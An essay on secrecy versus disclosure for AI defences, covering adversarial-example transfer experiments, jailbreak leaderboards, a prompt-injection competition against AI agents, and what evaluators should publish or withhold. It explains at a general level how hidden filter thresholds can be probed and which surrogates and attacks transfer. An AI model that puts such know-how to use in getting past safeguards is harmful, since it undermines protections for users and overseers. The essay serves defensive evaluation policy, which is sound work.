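An attack usually takes more effort when the attacker first has to work out how the defence operates, so a developer can make its system harder to break, at least for a while, by saying nothing about its filters. Security specialists call this "security by obscurity", usually as a criticism. A developer who relies on secrecy will also tend to test against attackers who don't know the defence, and the results will no longer hold once somebody finds out about it.

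### The case against relying on secrecy

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, set out computer security researchers' arguments and ask which apply to AI. They concede that the idea of protecting a system by hiding how it works is "in a technical sense correct", because attackers have more work to do if a developer installs the best available protections and also keeps them secret.

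Cryptographers object to secrecy as the main protection. A developer who believes that nobody will discover a weakness has less reason to look for it, but the weakness exists whether or not anyone has published an attack. Cryptographers therefore follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which the mathematician Claude Shannon later restated as the assumption that the enemy knows the system.

Secrecy can protect a defence until attackers learn about it. The denoising network that won the 2017 competition withstood attacks designed without knowledge of it, but not an ordinary gradient attack that took it into account.

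Secrecy also means fewer people can look for flaws. NIST chooses new cryptographic standards through competitions in which entrants must publish complete descriptions of their designs and other cryptographers try to break them. Companies then build the surviving designs into products whose other details they keep secret. Hall and colleagues consider this public testing essential even for such products. A developer of a closed-source system could likewise use a filtering method that outsiders have already attacked, without publishing everything about its own service.

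Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who points out that publishing a program's code improves security only if people study it and the developers fix the bugs promptly.

Public attacks can change common practice, as they did with anonymised data. Organisations once published supposedly anonymous records, including the viewing histories of Netflix customers, and researchers then identified some of the people in them. Critics had already doubted the methods, but practice changed only after the attacks worked, when the published data could no longer be taken back.

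Hall and colleagues also describe a difficulty that they believe has no good parallel in security research. Developers often train or adjust AI systems to do well on some measure, such as a score for how much a message resembles spam. A reviewer can't fully understand the system without knowing the measure, but if the developer publishes it, spammers can write messages that score well on it, and it becomes less useful. The usual argument for disclosure, which comes from cryptography, leaves out this drawback.

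### What makes a good secret

Every secure system keeps something secret, if only a password or a key. According to Carlini and colleagues, the secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract with queries.

A defence that makes a fresh random choice for every input can meet both conditions, even if attackers know the probabilities. Adding the same secret list of numbers to every output does not meet them, because an attacker who can predict the normal output can subtract it from the output they receive to recover the secret.

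The table applies the two conditions to several things that a developer might want to hide.

| Secret | Can the developer replace it cheaply? | Can queries reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Key of a sound cipher | Yes | No |
| Fresh random choice for each input | Yes, it changes every time | No |
| Model's weights | No | Partly, because an attacker can train a copy on the answers |
| Filter's threshold | Yes, but only within a narrow range | Yes, especially if the interface returns scores |
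| Existence of a defence | No | Often |

Weights fail the first condition, because replacing them means training the model again. Even retraining may not restore security, because attacks built on a stolen model may still work on its replacement, whereas a new cipher key makes the stolen one useless. In the *Random Spiking* experiments, pictures that fooled several similarly trained classifiers were much more likely to fool another one than pictures built on a single surrogate. A developer still has good reasons to keep the weights secret, but it should not claim that a system is robust if that depends on nobody ever obtaining them.

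A threshold is easier to change. Suppose a filter gives each message a score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.80. The developer can lower the threshold to 0.75 in a minute, but its choice is limited, because a very low threshold would block harmless messages and a very high one would let harmful messages through. If only thresholds between 0.70 and 0.90 are acceptable, and the developer sets them to two decimal places, there are 21 possible values, whereas a modern cipher key may have 2¹²⁸. An attacker who can get a harmful message to score below 0.70 doesn't need to know the threshold.

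An attacker may also find a hidden threshold by querying the system. If the interface returns scores and the attacker can produce messages with any score, seven queries are enough to locate the threshold to within 0.01. Hiding the scores makes this harder, but attackers will still learn something from which messages get through.

Whether a system has a defence is a poor secret because the answer can only be yes or no. If the answer leaked, the developer could change it only by removing the defence or adding one where there was none. A chatbot's refusals and error messages often reveal that it has a filter. The clues are subtler in image classifiers, which usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures if they have been trained to resist attacks.

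Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and they regard resisting such an attacker as the bare minimum. In a 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner used this kind of attacker to show that some defences failed even against it, but they now discourage other researchers from citing that paper to justify assuming an unaware attacker.

### What attackers gain from knowing that a defence exists

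Even a poor secret may have some value. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured what attackers gain from learning that an image classifier has a defence, but not which one. They studied transfer attacks in which the attacker submits each picture only once and so cannot learn from the target's answers.

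Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks using 181 models, 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. About half the models had a defence against adversarial examples, such as adversarial training. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet, and any wrong label counted as a success. The table gives their reported average share of pictures that the targets mislabelled.

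| Dataset | Target | No attack | Attack from an undefended surrogate | Attack from a defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate and the target both had a defence or both lacked one. Using a defended surrogate against an undefended CIFAR-10 model reduced the model's error rate under attack by 52 percentage points. The difference was much smaller against defended models, where no combination did very well.

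The pattern did not hold for every attack. Two of the weakest, BIA and SSAH, did better against defended ImageNet models when they started from an undefended surrogate. Another attack, LGV, worked well against undefended models whether its surrogate was defended or undefended. Fenaux and colleagues suggest this is because LGV continues to train the surrogate, which may gradually weaken its defence.

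Fenaux and colleagues tested ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, ranging from the least to the most robust, and found that more robust surrogates did not reliably produce better attacks. The attacker could therefore choose between a defended and an undefended surrogate knowing only whether the target had a defence, not how good it was.

### The ImageNet game

Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much this fact is worth. The attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate, and the developer chooses a defended or undefended classifier. The attacker's payoff is the percentage of pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The developer wants this to be as low as possible, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. For VNI-FGSM, a gradient attack designed to transfer between models, the ImageNet payoffs are:

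| Attacker's surrogate | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Suppose first that the developer hides its choice. It uses the undefended classifier for a share q of pictures and the defended one for the rest, choosing at random each time. The attacker's expected payoffs are

undefended surrogate: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q

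defended surrogate: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q

The attacker will use whichever surrogate gives the higher payoff. As q rises, the first payoff increases and the second falls, so the developer keeps the higher of the two as low as possible by making them equal:

30.01 + 28.15q = 36.41 − 1.57q

q = 6.40 / 29.72 ≈ 0.215

The developer should use the undefended classifier for 21.5% of pictures. Both payoffs are then equal, and the attacker can expect about 36.07% of all pictures to be misclassified, including those that would be misclassified without an attack.

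The attacker can guarantee the same result by using an undefended surrogate 5.3% of the time and a defended one otherwise, which gives 36.07 whichever classifier the developer uses. Neither side can do better against a sensible opponent, so this is the value of the game.

Now suppose the developer has to choose one classifier and announce it. The attacker then uses a surrogate of the same type, and its payoff is 58.16 if the classifier is undefended and 36.41 if it is defended. The developer therefore chooses the defended classifier, and the attacker's payoff is 0.34 points higher than when the choice was hidden.

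### Announcing the odds but hiding the draw

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency harms security in this game. However, they only let the developer announce one of the two classifiers. A developer could instead announce that it will use the undefended classifier for 21.5% of pictures, and keep secret only which pictures those will be. The attacker would then know the whole strategy and still get 36.07 with either surrogate.

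John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that in every zero-sum game with a finite number of choices, the developer's best random mixture gives the same result whether or not the attacker knows the odds. The developer therefore loses the 0.34 points by being predictable, and can avoid that loss while disclosing its method completely.

The argument also agrees with Kerckhoffs's principle. The method and the odds are public, like the design of a cipher, and the random draw serves as the key. The draw meets both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions, because the developer makes a new one for each picture and earlier draws contain no information about the next.

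A developer that chooses the wrong odds can benefit from hiding them. If it used each classifier half the time, an attacker who wrongly assumed that it always used the defended one would score 35.6. An attacker who knew the odds would switch surrogates and score 44.1. Secrecy would therefore lower the attacker's score by 8.5 points, but only until somebody discovered the odds. The developer would do better to choose the right odds, although in practice it can only estimate the payoffs needed to calculate them.

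Choosing a classifier at random also works badly if attackers can submit the same picture repeatedly. With ten submissions, the chance that at least one reaches the undefended classifier is 1 − 0.785¹⁰, or about 91%. The developer could always send the same picture to the same classifier, but attackers could then gradually learn how the system assigns pictures.

### How large the effect is

Fenaux and colleagues analysed 18 such games, one for each combination of attack and dataset. Announcing the choice of classifier raised the attacker's payoff by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points in 11 games and made no difference in the other seven.

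A real attacker would also choose among the nine attacks. When Fenaux and colleagues allowed the attacker to choose, disclosure gave no advantage on CIFAR-10 and an advantage of 0.18 points on ImageNet.

Even these small figures depend on how the games count errors. The payoffs include pictures that the classifier would have got wrong without an attack, which are 24.22% for the undefended ImageNet classifiers and 28.34% for the defended ones. Subtracting these from the VNI-FGSM payoffs leaves the errors that the attack added:

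| Attacker's surrogate | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33.94 | 1.67 |
| Defended | 10.62 | 8.07 |

The defended classifier is now better for the developer whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the developer should always use it and loses nothing by announcing this. In the original game, the developer did best by occasionally using an undefended classifier, but only because undefended classifiers are more accurate on ordinary pictures.

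After the same subtraction, disclosure makes the developer worse off in only four of the 18 games, by at most about 0.27 points. The right version depends on the developer's aim. The original payoffs suit a developer who wants as many correct labels as possible while every picture is under attack. The adjusted payoffs better measure how much harm an attacker can do.

It also matters that the attacker has only one submission. If the attacker can upload two versions of a picture, one from each kind of surrogate, at least one will succeed at least 58.16% of the time against an undefended classifier and at least 36.41% of the time against a defended one. These are the rates an attacker with one upload could expect if told which classifier was in use. A second upload therefore helps the attacker at least as much as knowing whether the classifier is defended.

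The experiments give much stronger evidence about how to test a defence than about whether to hide it. Many earlier studies of transfer attacks used only undefended surrogates. Against defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.61 percentage points to the error rate, while the best from a defended surrogate added 17.19, or 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the best attack from a defended surrogate added 2.15 times as much error as the best from an undefended one. A developer who hid its defence and assumed that attackers would use undefended surrogates could underestimate the error rate under attack by over 12 points, while hiding the defence would lower that rate by about one point at most.

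Fenaux and colleagues argue that if one minor fact can help attackers, the same conflict probably exists in more complicated settings. They also suggest that a developer could gain more from secretly combining different defences. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not test them. Attackers can gain a great deal from the details of a weak defence, as the denoising network shows, so developers have a reason to replace such a defence as well as hide it.

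### Closed weights and concealed defences

Research on language models provides better evidence for keeping weights secret than for hiding defences. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review published in October, examines fully transparent models, whose developers publish the weights, all or most of the training data, and the pipeline, including the code and documentation for building the model. Examples include OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5.

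Zingg and colleagues conclude that for jailbreaks, openness currently helps attackers more than defenders. They consider what each component adds:

- With the weights, attackers can use methods that sometimes outperform the best query-only attacks. They can also cheaply train away the model's refusals, and some of the attacks they develop work on other models too.
- The training data could show attackers which languages are rare in the model's safety training. Earlier studies found that jailbreaks in less common languages succeed more often.
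- The pipeline can reveal how the safeguards work. Zingg and colleagues cite "some evidence" that access to them makes attacks more successful. People who want to plant harmful material in the training data can also use a description of the data filter to avoid it.

The evidence is strongest for the weights. The review gives no estimate of how much a description of the safeguards alone would help an attacker, and Zingg and colleagues ask future researchers to measure the risk that each component adds.

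The benefits of open-source software may not carry over to language models. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the developer can usually correct a few lines of code, and users who install the update are safe. Quick repairs to a language model are less reliable and sometimes only hide the problem, while retraining it is expensive. If the weights are public, the old version stays available even after a repair. Someone who wants dangerous information has no reason to install the update, and their victims may never have used the model.

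A company avoids several of these problems if it keeps the weights private and publishes only a description of its defences. It can change a filter for every user on the same day or withdraw an unsafe version, and its monitoring and account bans keep working. A weakness in the model itself may still be hard to repair, but the company can add a filter in front of the model. An attacker who downloads the weights gets a private copy of the model that the company can never recall, as well as the knowledge a description would give.

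Openness also helps defenders. Researchers learned much of what they know about language models' weaknesses by studying open-weight models, and have applied these findings to closed ones, as Zingg and colleagues note. Zingg and colleagues offer no general rule, and they recommend considering weights, data and pipeline separately. Their review therefore gives a company good reason to keep its weights closed, but much less reason to conceal every filter around them.

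Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, claim the opposite, that the secrecy of closed models provides no tangible protection against sophisticated attacks. They collected 37 attack methods and tested 20 models. The average attack success rate was 49%, and many closed models did badly. The two models with averages below 30%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 13% and GPT-5.2 at 23%, were both closed, while the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 72%.

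These results show that a closed model can be easy to jailbreak, but not whether secrecy helps, because the models also differ in their training and safeguards. GPT-5.2 might have done worse if attackers had known more about it, and DeepSeek-V3.2 might have done just as badly if its weights had been secret.

A developer can test how much hiding the design of its filters protects its own system. It would recruit several teams of similar skill and give them the same accounts, time and harmful requests. Half the teams would see only what customers see. The others would also receive a description of the filters, which makes theirs a partial-knowledge test. The difference between the two groups' success rates would estimate the protection secrecy adds.

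Suppose the uninformed teams get harmful answers to an average of 4% of requests and the informed teams to 6%. Hiding the filters then adds little protection, and a leak of the design would do little harm. If the informed teams succeed on 40%, secrecy is stopping nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise work. The developer should keep the design secret for now, but it should repair the filters urgently and plan for attackers to eventually succeed on 40% of requests.

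## What to publish from an evaluation and what to withhold

A developer that keeps the design of its filters secret can still publish a good deal about how it tested them. Most parts of an evaluation report are much more useful to a customer or regulator than to an attacker, so the developer can decide separately whether to publish each part.

Because nobody can take back a published result, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, treated every disclosure as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm it could cause, even if unlikely. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks with its member organisations, ran this one on eight open-weight models.

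### The parts of a report

| Part of the report | What a reader can check | What an attacker gains | Does the gain end after a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat scenarios tested | Whether the test covered the attackers they worry about | A hint about which kinds of attack nobody tested | Yes, once the developer has tested and closed the gaps |
| Configuration, including the version and active safeguards | Whether the result applies to the product they use | A list of the layers to get past, some of which refusals already reveal | No, but the gain is usually small |
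| Testers' skill and hours | Whether a low success rate could be due to a weak test | A rough idea of the effort needed | Yes, if the fix makes attacks harder |
| Overall results with margins of error | How systems compare, and whether a difference could be due to chance | The name of the weakest system or domain | Yes, if the developer can update every copy |
| Grading rules | Whether a "success" was really harmful | Almost nothing | There is little gain to end |
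| Classes of attack | Which kinds of attack the test covered | Ideas to try, most of them already public | Only partly, because new versions may work |
| Attack parameters | Whether the attack was strong enough, and whether repeating it gives the same result | Less trial and error | On the repaired system, but not elsewhere |
| Test questions | Whether the questions are realistic, varied and harmful | Ideas for what to ask, and sometimes technical details | No |
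| Working inputs | Whether the attack really worked | Something to use at once, without any skill | Only for that exact input on that system |
| Failures and fixes | Whether the developer repaired what the testers found | A hint about where a repair may be incomplete | Yes, if variations of the attack also fail |

The configuration tested can change what a result means, and disclosing it has little downside. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends that companies report results before and after they apply their safeguards. The result with safeguards shows what a customer could get today, and the result without them shows how much the safeguards have to prevent.

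Attack parameters need more care. A test of an image filter is hard to interpret unless the report gives the size of the change to the image and the number of queries, and an attacker couldn't learn how to build the picture from either number. The name of the surrogate whose pictures transferred best is more sensitive, because attackers would then know which model to practise on. A developer could publish the numbers immediately and name the surrogate after repairing the filter. For a jailbreak, the parameters may include which techniques to combine and in what order, and publishing those can amount to publishing the attack itself.

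Publishing test questions can be risky even when the model refuses to answer them, because a good question about a dangerous subject may contain expert knowledge. When Timm and colleagues printed an example about drug-resistant bacteria, they replaced the organisms' names with placeholders so that readers can see the kind of help requested without learning the details.

### When publication adds danger

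Publishing an item adds little danger if attackers already have it. If they don't, the danger depends on whether the item still works on the tested system and whether it works on others. A fix protects the tested system but not other systems where the item works.

Publishing a combination of techniques can reveal something new even if each technique is already public. Most of the techniques in FAR.AI's collection were already public, so a list of them gives attackers little new information. But on the weaker models, the combinations that an expert chose worked far more often than random ones. Nobody had published a list of the combinations that work best, and one would save an attacker a lot of time.

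Developers can also easily misjudge whether an attack still works. Timm and colleagues usually rewrote public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts. The same idea often still worked in a new form. A developer should therefore try variations of an input on the repaired system before calling it harmless and publishing it.

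The best evidence on transfer comes from a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 participants hid instructions in emails, web pages and code that an AI agent would read. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending messages or changing files. The participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

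Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba and one of the weaker ones, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the transfer may be due to participants reusing their own successful attacks on several models. The organisers had also asked for the companies' extra filters to be off.

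These results suggest that a working attack on a well-defended system is the most dangerous kind to publish. It is likely to work on weaker systems too, and attackers would have more trouble finding it themselves. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 with few resources but found none on Claude Fable 5, so publishing one for Claude Fable 5 would save an attacker far more work than publishing one for Grok 4.5.

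The decision to publish should depend on the possible harm as well as the ease of attack. Maple and colleagues considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, whether the information had any lawful use, and whether attackers lacked information or mainly lacked materials. An attack that works on only one obscure system may still be too dangerous to publish if it lets someone obtain the missing step in making a weapon.

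For example, in the chatbot test described earlier, 20 of 100 requests drew a harmful answer. Suppose 12 of the 20 inputs use a published technique, and after a repair, those inputs and variations of them no longer work on the chatbot and don't work on six other systems. The developer can publish those 12 without the answers if the questions themselves are safe to print. Five more inputs no longer work on the chatbot but still work on a competitor's, so the developer should hold them back until the competitor has repaired its system. The last three still work on the chatbot and should stay private. All 20 should count towards the published success rate.

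### What evaluators have released

Gray Swan released 95 attacks from the competition, all of which had succeeded against Qwen3 VL and failed against every closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, while the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, received everything. Dziemian and colleagues also published the test environment so other researchers can test their own attacks. They described the most widely effective attacks only in general terms.

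It is sensible to publish the attacks that did not transfer to closed models, but the evidence that they don't transfer is limited because Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model. An attack with a 5% chance of working on each of ten closed models would fail on all ten about 60% of the time, so some of the 95 attacks may occasionally work on closed models.

The release also creates a risk for people who use Qwen, because Alibaba can't update copies they have already downloaded. This would matter less for a jailbreak, since anyone who wants harmful answers from an open-weight model can train away its refusals. A prompt injection, however, targets somebody else's copy, which the attacker can't retrain. Attackers could find such inputs by practising on a private copy, but the published ones save them that work.

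Attacks that developers cannot easily fix call for more caution. UK AISI's February 2026 announcement, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that an automated attack found universal jailbreaks against filters deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI gave both companies the results before publication, and both developed specific defences. AISI then published a description of the attack, because it matters to anyone trying to secure an AI system, but withheld the code, the working inputs and some details of the method.

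A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with UK AISI's help. Someone with only the public description would probably need longer, although one person's experience is weak evidence. AISI also disclosed that the accounts it used were exempt from bans. This detail hardly helps attackers, but readers learn from it that an ordinary customer would have had more trouble.

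FAR.AI published the number and types of techniques in its collection, its graders' error rates and the formula behind its prices. It redacted the operational details of successful jailbreaks and used numbers instead of names for the techniques in its chart of which ones help most. The companies received an unredacted copy before the release, and governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for one.

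FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says that FAR.AI deliberately withheld some attacks, but gives no reason. The withheld attacks could be useful in a later test. If a company's model resists every attack that FAR.AI has shown the company but fails against the withheld ones, the company has probably blocked specific attacks without fixing the general weakness.

Evaluators also disagree about whether to name weak systems. FAR.AI published the number of universal jailbreaks it found for each model in each domain. This helps attackers choose a target, but it also helps buyers choose a supplier and pressures companies to fix weaknesses. MLCommons published an overall grade for each model, but it broke down results by type of harm or attack only for all eight models combined.

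The difference makes some sense because FAR.AI tested closed models, which their developers can repair for every user, while MLCommons tested open-weight ones. Maple and colleagues say another reason is that they could not yet calculate proper margins of error. Their automated grader made more mistakes than they had aimed for, and they had only 24 original questions for each type of harm. They plan to publish more detailed results for each model once they can calculate these margins.

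A severe harm is not always a reason to disclose less. MLCommons expects to make an exception for weapons capable of mass harm, where it may never publish results for individual models. It gave child sexual exploitation equally close scrutiny, but expects to publish results for each model because child safety experts said they would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

Withholding details also leaves readers unable to explain some results. Across all eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% without an attack to 18.7% with one, but three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have misunderstood the altered questions, or may have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. The grader may also have made mistakes. Someone with the prompts and answers could begin to tell these explanations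 apart, but MLCommons shares them only with authorised auditors and researchers. Before publication, a member organisation reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks.

### Secret test sets

Some evaluators withhold material mainly to keep it from developers rather than attackers. If a developer trains its model on published test questions, or adjusts the model's answers until a published grader accepts them, the score improves without the model becoming safer. MLCommons therefore publishes its grading criteria and error rates but not its grading models, their instructions or their thresholds. FAR.AI named its grading model and gave the thresholds, which makes its results easier to check but also makes it easier for developers to tune their models to the grader.

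In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) discuss the same problem in tests of language models' general abilities. They cite an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues wrote new questions to match GSM8k, a popular public set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new questions, which suggests they had seen the public ones, or close copies, during training.

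Secret questions reduce this kind of tuning, but outsiders can't look for mistakes in them. Vendrow and colleagues corrected faulty questions in GSM8k. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original version, but Llama made eight times as many on the corrected one. If the questions had been secret, outsiders couldn't have discovered this, and a buyer might have gone on believing that the two models were equally good.

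Secrecy also leaves room for selective reporting. Cruz and Aji cite a finding by Singh and colleagues about Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Companies had tested up to 27 private versions of a model there before making one public, and disclosed only the best score.

The same practice could make a weak safeguard look much better. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model, each on a different random sample of 400 harmful requests, and the true attack success rate is 5% for every version. Chance alone would typically bring the lowest measured rate down to about 3%. A developer who published only that figure would appear to have cut successful attacks by two-fifths.

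Cruz and Aji propose a "sealed exam" that keeps the questions secret only until the test is over:

1. The organisers publish the rules, budgets and scoring method, but not the questions or even the types of task.
2. They lock the questions in an encrypted file and publish its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. Each developer commits to one version of its model before seeing any questions.
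4. The organisers run every model with the same software and settings.
5. They publish the scores, and then the questions and the code, so that others can check the results.

If the organisers discover a scoring error during the test, they have to disclose it, correct the software and rerun every model. A developer has to pick one version before the test, so it can't choose the best of 27 afterwards.

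The proposal would need changes for a test of safeguards, because the organisers could not publish questions that contain dangerous knowledge or inputs that still get past the safeguards. They could instead give the encrypted file and its key to an independent reviewer, who would check that the file's hash matches the published one. A matching hash would show that nobody changed the questions, but the organisers could still leave some runs out of their report, so they should also announce the number of runs in advance.

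To test a closed-source system, organisers usually have to send their questions through the developer's interface, where the developer can record them. The questions then stay secret only for the first test, unless the developer agrees not to keep them and somebody can check that it hasn't. The organisers also have to trust the developer's word that the version behind the interface is the one it committed to.

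Some evaluators use both public and private questions. AILuminate, the general safety test on which MLCommons based its jailbreak benchmark, has more than 24,000 questions in each language, split between a public practice set and a private official set. A model that does much better on the practice set than on the official set has probably learned the practice questions. Cruz and Aji object that developers can still tune their models to the type of task without seeing the official questions.

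Organisers can also replace the questions regularly. Gray Swan planned to repeat its competition with new scenarios and newer models, and by August 2026 it had held six rounds, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Once questions are replaced, it is less important to keep the old ones secret from developers, but old attacks that still work can be as dangerous as before.

### Making reports comparable

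Even honest reports are of limited use if every company measures something different. In 2026 GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, made seven recommendations for how companies should report on the measures that keep people from using their models to cause biological harm. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* groups them under four principles:

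- **Comparability.** Companies should report how their safeguards do on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk and the share of harmless prompts that the safeguards wrongly block. They should also report in a standard way how easily attackers can get past the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do.
- **Different versions of a product.** Companies should report separately on each major way they offer the model, because the safeguards may differ between platforms and types of customer.
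- **Change over time.** Companies should say how the requirements for safeguards will rise as the model becomes more helpful to someone planning biological harm. They should also report how they reassess the safeguards after new findings.
- **Legitimate science.** Companies should give vetted researchers special access as models become more capable, and add other forms of oversight if they relax the model's restrictions for them.

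The figure for harmless prompts gives attackers almost no information, and it is especially useful because it shows whether a filter stops jailbreaks only by blocking harmless prompts too, as PromptGuard does.

Separate results for each category of biological risk are harder to publish safely, because they show attackers where the safeguards are weakest. MLCommons decided not to publish them for individual models. A company with a closed model can do better by fixing the safeguards in the weakest category, testing again and then publishing both results. It can also show how easily attackers can get past the safeguards by reporting the hours or money its testers needed, without describing what they did.

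A company that followed these recommendations would still not give a full account of its safeguards. GovAI's researchers acknowledge that current evaluations mostly test safeguards on the model and leave out parts of the wider system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. They outline how companies might eventually combine results for all these safeguards into a single "safeguard level", but call this framework preliminary.

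STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, covers a neighbouring subject. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, designed it for benchmarks that measure how much a model knows about chemical and biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The standard is a checklist in six parts, and most of its questions also suit a test of robustness:

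| Part of the checklist | Examples of what a report should give |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The capability and threat in question, what result would cause concern, and a sample question with its answer |
| Design and grading | The number of questions, how the developer wrote the grading criteria, and how well graders agreed |
| Getting the model to perform | The exact version, which safeguards were on, and the techniques used to get the best performance |
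| Results | Averages or maximums, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | How people did on the same test, or why that comparison would not make sense |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, disagreements about it, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

Answering the questions about interpretation would also improve reports on safeguards. For example, a developer might write before the test that it will delay the release if skilled testers find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours. Readers could then see whether it kept that commitment. Without such a statement, a developer whose testers found one after 60 hours could call the result acceptable, and nobody outside would know that it had hoped the safeguards would hold for longer.

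McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details are too dangerous to publish. The developer can leave them out if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government safety institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. This is better than an unexplained gap, but the statement is useful only if the third party explains what it saw and whether it agreed with the developer's conclusions.

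Someone outside the company needs to see the evidence, because companies in other industries have misrepresented theirs. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. An AI developer could similarly mislead readers by publishing only the tests in which its safeguards held. STREAM makes such selective reporting harder to hide, but it only sets out what to report, so a badly designed test could still meet every requirement.

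### The unpublished US exercise

Governments can also withhold results for reasons that have little to do with security. In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company, ran a two-day exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where about 40 AI researchers attacked several AI systems. These included Meta's open-weight model Llama, a program that generates video avatars and a security product. The participants found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays an investigation by WIRED.

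The organisers finished a report, but NIST never published it. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. One participant suspected that the reason was the new administration's opposition to diversity programmes. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so these explanations come from people who mostly spoke anonymously.

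Security concerns could have justified withholding some of the 139 findings, especially those about Llama, because Meta can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. But they didn't justify withholding the whole report. The participants used NIST's own framework for AI risks and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful. Publishing that criticism would have helped other testers without helping attackers. NIST could also have published the number of successful attacks, their general types and how long the testers worked, without including any working inputs.

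Representatives of the companies attended the exercise, so they may have learned enough to repair their products. Other developers and customers didn't have that chance. The Decoder points out that the AI plan the Trump administration published in July 2025 called for the same kind of testing that the unpublished report described.

Organisers can make this kind of suppression harder by agreeing on a publication date before the test and writing down who may remove material and for what reasons. An official who wanted to withhold the whole report would then have to say which part would help an attacker.

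## Who may see the full results

A developer can give the full results of an evaluation to a few trusted readers, such as outside evaluators, a government institute or a regulator, and publish only a summary. FAR.AI and MLCommons did something like this with the material they withheld. The trusted readers can check details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish, so the public doesn't have to take the developer's word for the result.

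*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a regular service in which private auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information would verify what leading AI companies claim about safety and security. It argues that companies in many industries have a poor record of assessing themselves, and that governments may not have enough experts to do all the checking.

### Three levels of access

Companies and evaluators had no common way to describe how much an evaluator could see, so Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Each level includes everything in the one before. The levels were designed for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with making weapons, but much of the access they list concerns safeguards.

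| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator can do | Query the model before release, with or without refusals and filters, and read its raw reasoning | Retrain it on custom data, and see word probabilities and the filters' responses | Read and change its internal calculations, and inspect the filters directly |
| What the developer discloses | The system prompt, the safeguards and their performance, and brief statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of internal tests, and settings for tools | Full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, and the make-up of the training data |
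| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it might be suitable | Minor updates, or models with low risk | Models with significantly greater capabilities | Models whose release depends on the evaluation |
| Main security risk | Misuse of the version without refusals | Leaks of ways around the safeguards, or of details of the model's design | Reverse engineering, possibly including recovery of the weights |

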